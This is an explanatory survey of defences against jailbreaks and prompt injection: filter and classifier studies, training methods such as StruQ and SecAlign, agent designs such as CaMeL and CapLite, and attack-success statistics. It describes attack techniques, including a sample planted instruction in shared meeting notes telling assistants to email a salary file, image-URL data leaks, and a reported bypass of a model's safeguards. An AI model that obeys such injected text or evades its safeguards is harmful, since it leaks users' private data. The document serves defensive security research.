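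Finding these jailbreaks now takes much longer for some models. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second. The attacks worked on 98% of requests for the first model and 89% for the second.

The institute doesn't name the two models, and the two times measure somewhat different work. The attack on the first model was already public, so the expert only had to find and apply it. For the second model, the expert had to invent an attack, which took seven hours. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Once somebody has invented an attack, others can reuse it in minutes until the company blocks it.

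The improvement is also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same research, Davies, of the institute's jailbreak team, says one company's latest model took about 30 minutes to break and another's took about five hours. On a single model, jailbreaks for biological requests took about five hours to find, while those for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Models whose weights anyone can download are weaker still, because an attacker can switch off a separate classifier and the developer can't recall the model to repair it.

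Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, and says that smarter models have contributed little. Data from a public attack competition support this, since the models' GPQA scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, if it understands text that a weaker monitoring model can't.

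Davies expects attackers to keep improving too, and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against determined adversaries. The institute supports safeguards because strong filters on the leading models give governments and companies time to prepare before someone offers the same abilities without a filter. It expects that to happen eventually, since any given level of ability becomes cheaper to build each year.

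### Wider coverage and the safety margin

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wouldn't offer it to the public without new classifiers. These cover cyberattacks, most questions about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a harmless request flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

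According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries, but the new classifiers clearly interfere with far more harmless work. Anthropic had widened the list of subjects, and the added subjects have many more legitimate uses. For example, a security engineer searching her own company's code for flaws types much the same request as someone who has stolen that code.

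Anthropic therefore sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. To miss fewer attacks, it also sets its classifiers' threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin can also limit what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary between blocked and allowed requests only slightly, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may reach only requests that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

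An outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers in over 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

### Retraining as a patch

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended the model for everyone.

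Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. When the company repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique anyway, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

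This is the same cycle as adding a line to a blocklist after an attack, with two advantages. The new classifier runs on the company's servers, so it protects every user at once. It also learns from examples, so it may catch variations of the technique that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic doesn't report how often it catches such variations. That figure would be useful because many fixes in vm2 were bypassed.

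Each patch can also make the filter stricter, just as pysandbox's protections restricted the sandbox until it was almost useless. Anthropic has so far been able to undo some of this strictness. In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while continuing to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests that most of the original blocks were on harmless questions.

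The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September, and its system card (a technical report) describes a similar compromise. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, but says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than those of Anthropic's Opus 5.

The company also reports in the system card that it has no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of five levels on a draft scale that Anthropic published in July, so the claim does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, including those rated high, the next level down. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily someone could discover them.

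For the riskier legitimate work, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, Anthropic accepts that the text of a request isn't enough to decide whether to allow it. The decision depends on who is doing the work and whether they have permission. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can currently use Fable 5.2 with its safeguards in place. Organizations that do security or biomedical research can apply through a verification programme to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

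## Separating instructions from data, and limiting what agents can do

Parameterized queries and operating-system sandboxes protect a program without anyone having to recognize an attack. Researchers have tried to build an equivalent of each for language models. Some train the model to follow instructions only from the parts of the prompt that a trusted person wrote. Others assume that an attacker may take control of the model, and limit what the agent can do if that happens.

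### A prepared statement for prompts

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) follows the model of the prepared statement. An application passes its instruction and the outside text separately to a small program called the front end, which assembles the prompt with reserved markers between the parts. The front end also deletes anything in the outside text that could pass for a marker, so an attacker can't fake the boundary. It repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. Yahoo's webmail filter didn't do this in 2006, and one of its deletions created a working script.

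This part of StruQ is a sound blocklist because its designers chose the markers and know all of them. But the markers work only if the language model has learned what they mean, whereas a database engine contains code that treats a bound value as data.

Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two small open models. Half of their training examples were ordinary requests. In the other half, they added an unrelated instruction to any data the example contained and used a reply to the trusted instruction alone as the correct answer. Attacks written by hand then succeeded at most 2% of the time. Attacks optimized by computer for each prompt succeeded much more often. The strongest, which requires access to the model's weights, worked 58% of the time on one model, down from 97%, and 56% of the time on the other.

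A follow-up by an overlapping team, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the training goal. StruQ's training minimizes this quantity:

`−log p(good answer | attacked prompt)`

This makes the good answer more likely, but the training data contains no bad answers for the model to learn to avoid. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies to the same attacked prompt, teaching it to prefer the reply that answers the trusted instruction over the one that answers the injected instruction. The SecAlign paper reports that on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, hand-written attacks never succeeded and the strongest optimized attack succeeded 8% of the time.

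Most applications give a model text from more than two sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives the developer's message the highest priority, followed by the user's message, the model's own output, and text from tools and websites. It compares a model without such ranks to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's full privileges.

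Lower-ranked instructions are often legitimate, though. A car dealer's chatbot should answer in Spanish if a customer asks it to. The model therefore has to judge whether each instruction is compatible with the ones ranked above it, whereas a database engine never has to make that judgment about a surname. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could avoid injections by never following lower-ranked instructions, but that this would "greatly damage" its usefulness. For web pages and for narrow tasks such as summarizing, they did train the model to ignore every instruction in the text it was processing.

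OpenAI has since improved the method. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini against attacks that another model generated during training. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 tests, some with human attackers, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. That cuts failures by more than half, but a patient attacker can still look for the rest.

### Why a learned preference is not a guarantee

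The original evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign mostly tested whether an attacker could make the model print one particular phrase. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of injected tasks. All scores run from 0 to 1, and an attack scores 1 if the model performs the attacker's task perfectly. Each cell in the table gives the result for a set of seven language tasks, then for a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

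| Version of Llama 3 8B | Score on ordinary tasks | Hand-written attack | Optimized attack | Optimized attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both defences work well against the hand-written attack. The optimized attacks were tested on only 50 and 25 cases and assume an attacker who has the model's weights, so their results are roughly the worst case. The loss of usefulness is harder to excuse, since the designers reported almost none. They compared their models' answers with those of a much older model, which both the defended and undefended versions usually beat. Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, in which OpenAI had deployed the instruction hierarchy. Without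 any adaptation, the hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it.

A parameterized query protects against every possible value, but in a language model, untrusted text goes through the same calculations as trusted text and influences every token that follows. Training makes the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, at least for instructions similar to the training examples, but an attacker can search for text on which the training had little effect.

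A model may also learn the wrong rule. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to distinguish trusted from untrusted text relied partly on the type of task and on how close the text was to the start of the prompt. These cues often gave the right answer in training, but neither shows who wrote the text. Engineers can add training examples that break each false cue, but according to the paper, this would probably become an "endless cycle" of finding the next one. Probes trained by Ye and colleagues revealed another false cue, as models treated text as the user's when it merely read like something a user would write.

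Developers can also use spotlighting, which means marking the untrusted text itself, for instance by putting tags around it or changing its formatting throughout. In the twelve-defence study, adaptive attacks beat spotlighting more than 95% of the time.

*ASIDE* (2025) marks data in a place where an attacker can't write. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so the word "delete" has different numbers in a document than in an instruction. Models built this way separated instructions from data better, even without any training against attacks. Like Google's `SafeHtml` type, ASIDE attaches a record of the text's origin to the text itself. But a compiler enforces Google's types, while the model has to learn what ASIDE's rotation means.

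### More attacks, weaker agents

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that training a model on more attacks may not make it more resistant. The researchers used two published tools that generate injections automatically, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

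The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection followed the injection in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the other. Training on the larger collection also produced the more vulnerable agent in two of the other three set-ups, which changed the model, the training method or both.

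Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that these percentages mean 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. The researchers had picked those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. In the other three set-ups, the two collections differed by only one or two tasks, so nearly all the evidence comes from a single comparison. The study also compares two trained agents with each other, so it doesn't show that either was easier to hijack than an agent without that training.

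The proposed explanation is still plausible. An attack tool is rewarded whenever an injection works, so once it finds a good trick it tends to reuse it. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's designers had reported that it produced these differences by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of training examples may then teach the model to resist only a few tricks, just as a blocklist with a thousand spellings of one entry still blocks only that entry.

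He and colleagues built a tool that groups attacks by technique and gives an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before. They also trained their agents to check each action against the user's request. Attackers who could revise an injection about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, across three models. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 65% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than before training. Cruder training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. When the team taught Llama 3.1 8B to copy recorded good behaviour, its completion rate on those tasks fell from 40% to about 16%.

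### Planning before reading

Training is worthwhile because it can make injections rarer, but an operator who gives an agent access to a bank account needs stronger protection. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) advises ordinary users not to combine three things in one agent: private data, text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An injected instruction can make an agent with all three leak the data, but an agent missing any one of them has no private data to leak, no way to receive the instruction, or no way to send the data out. An email assistant, however, needs all three to do its job.

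Developers have more options, because they can control when the agent reads untrusted text and what it can do afterwards. Willison reviews a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that describes six designs for doing this. In the most restrictive, the agent can start actions but never receives their results, so it could open a web page for the user but not read it.

Plan-then-execute is more flexible. The agent decides on all its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send a message to the boss's address. An instruction in a calendar entry might corrupt the message, but it can't change the recipient or add another email.

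Another design splits the reading among several models. For example, an agent asked to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department could give each file to a separate model that can answer only yes or no. Malicious text in a file could change whether that file is sent, but not whether any other file is.

In 2023 Willison proposed a design with two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can refer to without receiving its contents. The privileged model can have the quarantined model summarize a web page and the program display the summary, just as a parameterized query can use a surname that the database never parses.

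### Sending Bob the notes

Using two models doesn't by itself stop an attacker from tampering with the values passed between them. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on those values. Suppose someone asks an assistant to "send Bob the notes from yesterday's meeting". The notes are in a shared document that everyone at the meeting can edit, and one attendee has added an instruction for AI assistants to email the company's salary file to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read that instruction with the rest of the notes and might follow it.

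*CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, describes how the original divides the work. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. With invented function names, the plan might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes(meeting="yesterday")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
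```

The program has no line that opens the salary file. The planning model never receives the notes, so the hostile sentence in them can't cause it to add one.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. At the second line, it has a quarantined model extract Bob's address from the notes. The hostile sentence may well mislead this model, but the model has no tools, and the interpreter treats whatever it returns as a value for `address`, so the worst result here is a wrong address.

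To catch that, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The notes came from the shared document, and the people at the meeting may read them. The address came from the same document, so the interpreter marks it as possibly tampered with. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but they only describe values, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which carried the right to use something.

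Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the action, its arguments and their labels against a rule. The rule might allow a file to go only to people who can already read it. Bob can read the notes because he was at the meeting, so the email to him goes out. If the quarantined model had returned an outsider's address, the rule would stop the email. If another person from the meeting had inserted her own address, the rule would allow the email because she can already read the notes. Nothing would leak, but Bob wouldn't get them.

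An ordinary sandbox couldn't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that permits email also permits an email full of sensitive data. The paper also criticizes CaMeL's choice of language, because even restricted Python keeps features such as reflection and exceptions, which make it hard to prove where information can flow. Stinner had trouble with both features in pysandbox.

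Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens. For a strong model, that much protection seems worth a seven-point drop in task completion.

### Who writes the rules

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild their agent around its interpreter. FIDES, another 2025 design, also labels data by how trustworthy and how secret it is, and checks these labels before the agent acts. To use FIDES, developers have to adopt its planner.

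Progent is easier to add because it can sit between an existing agent and its tools. It checks each call against a list of rules, such as one that allows payments only to certain accounts. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them from the user's request. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), that model can also propose changes during the task. Progent automatically applies changes that tighten the rules and requires approval for any that loosen them. Its designers report that it cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

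A system that enforces rules protects only as well as those rules allow, and a weaker model may write worse ones. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran several of these systems on 15 open models, most small enough to run on a laptop, and had each model write its own rules or programs. They compared the results with those of their own system, CapLite, in which no model writes rules.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
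|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Progent's mistakes let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, while CaMeL's mostly caused tasks to fail, because the models often wrote programs that wouldn't run. On one model, this happened in 68% of cases. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Within one family of models, the share of attacks that got past Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest, and undefended agents also became easier to hijack as model size increased.

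CapLite derives its rules from the descriptions that come with each tool. If a tool's name or description begins with a verb such as "send" or "delete", CapLite treats the tool as one that changes something. It blocks tools that it can't classify. The model plans all actions that change something from the user's request, before it reads anything else. Later it may look up information and fill in missing details, but it can't add another action of this kind.

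Before each action, ordinary code checks every detail that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a web address. Each detail must exactly match something in the user's request. The user never typed Bob's address, so CapLite would ask the user to confirm it before sending him the notes.

The design rules out the actions that count as successful attacks, so the zero in the table mainly confirms that the code does what its designers intended. When the designers let the planning model add actions after it had read untrusted text, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When they removed the final check instead, 106 did.

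CapLite's guarantee is still the closest of these to a parameterized query's, because it holds no matter what instructions the model follows. But an attacker can still supply the text of a message, or a date or time, so when a user asks to reschedule a meeting, the attacker might use an injection to set the new time.

CapLite reduced task completion by 21 percentage points, which is a large drop. Only about a tenth of the failures came from requests for confirmation, which nobody answered in the tests. More often, the small models planned badly and left out an action the task needed. The drop might be smaller with stronger models, as CaMeL's 77% suggests. But the largest model in the comparison, with 35 billion parameters, completed 46% of tasks with CapLite and 78% without a defense.

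### What the restrictions leave open

Every system that labels data depends on the labels being right. The user's words usually count as trusted, so if someone copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into a request, the agent treats the stranger's words as the user's. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that FIDES, as its designers deployed it, treats unlabeled data as trusted. A programmer who forgets a label therefore creates a security hole, whereas forgetting an allowlist entry would only block something that should be allowed.

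In some tasks, untrusted text has to influence whether the agent acts. For example, a user might ask an agent to read a stranger's email and, if it is an invitation, add the event to the calendar. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day soon stop reading the requests.

Coding agents pose a similar problem because they need broad powers and read files that others have written. *Authority Is Not a String* tested an agent that received only the permissions each task required. An attack placed in a file of instructions for coding agents succeeded in 3 of 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 under the best conventional restrictions.

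An agent's actions can also leak information, even if it never sends the secret itself. Suppose the user asks the assistant to email Bob only if the notes mention a takeover. The email may contain nothing confidential, but anyone who learns whether Bob received it also learns something about the notes. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general kind in the CaMeL system and acknowledges that it remains vulnerable to them.

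None of these systems helps when the harm is in the text the model returns. A hidden sentence in a CV can raise the score that a recruiter's model gives it without triggering any forbidden action. CaMeL's designers say they don't try to prevent this. When Xu and colleagues counted attacks, they likewise left out the 20 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker only wants a particular sentence to appear in the agent's answer.

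The biggest uncertainty is how well these systems resist determined attackers. Most published figures come from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and fixed attacks had also made the detectors look good. Narisetty and colleagues ran one of the few adaptive tests, using Progent with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, the model that writes its rules, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

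This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The researchers tried only one hand-written attack, and they suspect that disguising it from the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey it. One of the three applications they tested had no successful attacks even without Progent, so the result depends on the other two. Their company also builds security tools of this type. The result is consistent with earlier tests by Progent's designers, who tried adaptive attacks on a stronger model and reported that between 0.5% and 4.2% succeeded.

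Progent's protection had drawbacks here too. The agent completed 27.1% of tasks, down from 45.2%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

Xu and colleagues wrote two attacks against CapLite's design, and neither succeeded in 272 attempts. An attacker who faces a fixed check has to find a harmful action that it allows or a bug in the code, because better wording won't get past it. That is probably much harder than fooling a classifier, but nobody has yet attacked CaMeL, FIDES or CapLite with the effort that went into the twelve-defence study.

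### Model output in databases and web pages

An agent's output often goes to a database or a browser, and these interpreters still have their old weaknesses. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) follow an attacker's text through a model and into other parts of a website. They conclude that the model usually passes the attacker's influence on to a component that trusts the model's output, rather than creating the flaw itself.

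In one documented case, a chatbot turned visitors' questions into SQL and ran the queries through an account that could read and change every table. In another, DeepSeek's chat page inserted the model's reply as live HTML, and the browser ran a script in the reply. A third application passed the model's reply to a template engine as if it were a template written by the programmer, and the engine executed the code in it.

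The usual remedies apply to the last two. The chat page should escape the reply, or run it through a sanitizer if it needs formatting. The other application should keep its template fixed and insert the reply as a value. Both remedies work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text.

The right protection for a SQL query depends on how much of it the model writes. If a shop's chatbot only has to look up a customer, the programmer can write the query in advance and let the model supply the name. A name like O'Brien then goes into a placeholder, as it would if someone had typed it into a form. But if the model writes the whole query, a placeholder can't help, because the query's structure also comes from the model. The application then has to rely on the other old precaution, a database account that can read only what the current visitor may see.

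Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also built a test application in which an attacker tries to make the model send requests from the server to addresses the server shouldn't contact. Seven models differed widely in how often they sent these requests. Switching to a more resistant model would reduce successful attacks, but the server would still accept any address the model gave it.

Google's guidance on agent security, which Kern co-wrote, recommends escaping an agent's output according to where it will appear, as Google's templates do. It also covers data leaks through image addresses, which escaping misses because the address may be valid HTML. Browsers load images automatically, so if a model's reply includes an image whose address contains private data, the browser sends that data to whoever runs the image's server. A site can prevent this by loading images only from a short list of approved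 domains.

Willison lists more than a dozen AI products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, in which researchers found ways to steal data with injected instructions. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route the data had left by.

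## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Website filters, browser filters and language sandboxes stood between hostile input and a program that would act on it. Prompt filters now do the same job for language models.

| What the filter checked | How it failed | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Text bound for a database (searches for SQL words, magic quotes) | It blocked names like Sandra and missed numbers, stored text and some encodings | Parameterized queries |
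| HTML from MySpace members and webmail senders | Browsers parsed the text differently, and one deletion created a script | Escaping and strict templates, or a parser-based sanitizer where people need formatting |
| Scripts that appeared in both a request and a page (Internet Explorer, Chrome) | Attackers found bypasses and turned the filters against safe pages | Content Security Policy, Trusted Types and repairs to the websites |
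| Functions and objects available to untrusted code (pysandbox, vm2) | Permitted objects led to forbidden ones | Separate processes, WebAssembly and virtual machines |
| Pages and documents that an agent reads | Adaptive attacks beat most detectors | Limits on the agent's actions, for some tasks |
| Requests about weapons or cyberattacks, and the replies | Skilled testers still find jailbreaks, though more slowly | Nothing yet |

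Narisetty and colleagues sum up the older cases as "detection lost and structure won". These cases include the memory bugs of the 1990s, in which an attacker's data overran into memory that controlled the program. Part of the remedy was to mark data as non-executable so that the processor won't run it.

The slogan is right about databases but slightly oversimplifies the problem for web pages. A webmail service still has to pick the safe markup out of a stranger's message, and filters protected most WordPress sites in July 2026 while their owners upgraded. Detection is no longer the main defence, but it still has many smaller uses.

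### Which weaknesses carry over

People can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so a blocklist can't cover every bad input to a language model, just as it couldn't for a database. Classifiers handle this variety far better than lists do. Shire and Kim's keyword list caught 3.5% of attacks, while the best detector they trained caught nearly all the ordinary ones. But a classifier still misses attacks that differ too much from its training examples, and Prompt Guard stopped almost no attacks once attackers left out a stock phrase.

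Parser mismatch is harder to fix in prompt filters than it was in conventional software. Android's developers could use the same parser in the component that verified an app and the one that installed it. A language model has no separate parser that a filter could share, and only the model itself processes a prompt exactly as the model does. Anthropic's probes come closest because they use the model's own activations, but engineers still have to train them to recognize which activations indicate harmful content.

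Prompt filters also still lack context. The effect of O'Brien's apostrophe depended on where a program would use it, and a database programmer could wait to handle it until that was known. With prompts, the missing fact is often about a person. A detector that screens only outside documents is at least checking the right source, but it may not have the user's request, which DataFilter needed to avoid deleting harmless instructions. A misuse classifier can't tell from the text whether the person asking for flaws in some code owns that code.

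Attackers could practise against browser filters on their own computers, and they can do the same with any detector they can download. A classifier on a company's servers is better protected because each failed attempt leaves a record. David C recommends that operators log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. An attacker can still open an ordinary account with the same service and practise on their own agent, but the company can monitor those attempts.

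False positives pushed browser makers to loosen their filters, because even rare mistakes broke pages for millions of people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. Outside testers soon ran into these safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the evaluator Artificial Analysis found that an older model answered about 8% of its test tasks in Fable 5's place, mostly science questions. Another evaluator, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Two months later, Anthropic removed most of the biology blocks. It was responding to the same pressure as the browser makers, but it had more room to loosen its filters.

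Some filters introduce new vulnerabilities. Internet Explorer's XSS filter made some safe pages vulnerable to XSS, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported a comparable side effect in Fable 5.1, where a filter against misuse apparently made the agent easier to hijack. In a coding test with a strong automated attacker, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier passed about 64% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful injection came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

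The requests that went to Opus 4.8 may have been more dangerous to begin with, and in a separate test the switch made no difference. But Anthropic found a related effect in its alignment tests. Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse with its fallbacks than alone, because the older models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic can probably fix this by choosing more robust fallback models, whereas Microsoft could hardly edit pages without creating openings for attackers.

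The last weakness is false confidence. Programmers saw less reason to fix an XSS bug when the browser reported blocking it, and a developer who buys an injection detector may give an agent more power than it should have. Published test results don't always help developers judge the risk. VentureBeat compared four AI companies in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, Meta gave results on AgentDojo, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

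### Who wrote the instruction

Willison has complained that developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and then ignore injection because they think the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer. The two problems also need different remedies.

In an injection, the attacker and the user are different people. The user's request is a separate record of what should happen, so ordinary software can check the agent's actions against it. If the user asked the agent to send Bob yesterday's notes, an email to a stranger is wrong, however persuasive the text hidden in the notes. CaMeL blocks such an email without having to recognize the attack.

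In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Suppose someone asks how to make a nerve agent. That request is an instruction, so separating instructions from data, as parameterized queries do, would not stop it even if the separation were perfect.

Databases have a similar problem when a customer sends a well-formed query for somebody else's orders. Permissions solve this because each order belongs to someone. A model's knowledge of chemistry isn't divided into records with owners, and the same facts help both a pharmacist and a poisoner. The harm also happens later, in a laboratory, where the company has no software to stop it.

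Besides the source of the instruction, it matters whether the harm comes from something the agent does or from the text it writes.

| Who wrote the instruction | Harm from an action | Harm from the text itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Software can restrict the action (an email to an outside address) | Restricting actions doesn't help (a CV that raises its own score) |
| The user | The operator can withhold the tool (no network access for a user who wants to attack a server) | Restricting actions doesn't help (instructions for a weapon) |

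Limits on actions therefore don't stop some injections, and Narisetty and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people act on more text from agents. The recruiter can at least have a person read the CVs before rejecting anyone. Structural limits can prevent some misuse. An agent without network access can't attack a server, though the user can copy the code it writes and run it elsewhere.

When a user wants harmful text, a developer has to rely on training, classifiers and control over who may use the model. The verification programmes that Anthropic runs for Mythos 5.2 resemble capability restriction, except that they limit people instead of programs. They also supply context that a classifier lacks, although an employee of a vetted organization can still misuse the access.

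### Ninety-nine per cent

Willison's case against filters is about injection, and he began making it within days of naming the problem. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat XSS and SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection. An engineer he quotes pointed out that the older remedies correct syntax mistakes, and that prompts have no formal syntax to correct. Willison also worried that a developer who had tested a prompt thoroughly against one version of a model might have to start again with the next. Similarly, vm2's users could become vulnerable by updating Node.js.

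Willison (2025) points out that a parameterized query, applied correctly, stops SQL injection every time. If he forgets one and somebody reports it, he can fix the mistake and be "back up to 100%". He argues that if this protection worked only 99% of the time, nothing that relies on a database would be safe.

Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection only when programmers apply them correctly, and programmers leave them out often enough that SQL injection ranks second among software weaknesses. But a programmer can find an unsafe query by reading the code, and a company can count how many remain. Nobody can read through a classifier and list the attacks it will miss, so fixing one missed attack doesn't make the protection complete.

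The other half of the argument is arithmetic. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

Against a filter that stops 99% of tries, an attacker who makes a hundred of them gets through 63% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent, as the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed. Those figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, although Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to a different Gray Swan test, of coding agents. Anthropic explains that thousands of expert testers attacked leading models in a public arena, and that Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) also gives the results for other models from late 2025.

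| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5 if its tries were independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

A simple model fits Opus 4.5's figures. Suppose 63% of the targets are vulnerable and 37% resist every attack in the collection. For the average success rate per try to be 4.7% across all targets, each try against a vulnerable target has to succeed about 7.5% of the time. Ten tries would then succeed against 34% of all targets and a hundred against 63%, almost exactly the measured rates.

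A model with two adjustable numbers can fit three results by luck, and the real targets surely vary more than the model assumes. If the model is roughly right, though, an attacker would gain almost nothing from a thousand more tries with the same attacks and would need a new kind of attack. Anthropic expected determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to do better than the benchmark showed, and wrote that it was not claiming "the problem is solved".

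Newer models resist attacks much better. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results on a later Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It stops at 15 tries, and its figures aren't comparable with the older ones because the attacks are different.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
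| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 tries in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of the others.

A score on a fixed set of attacks can quickly become outdated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 tries as 2.0%. By September, the rate was 4.8% on a version of the benchmark with 670 new attacks. Other test conditions may also have changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

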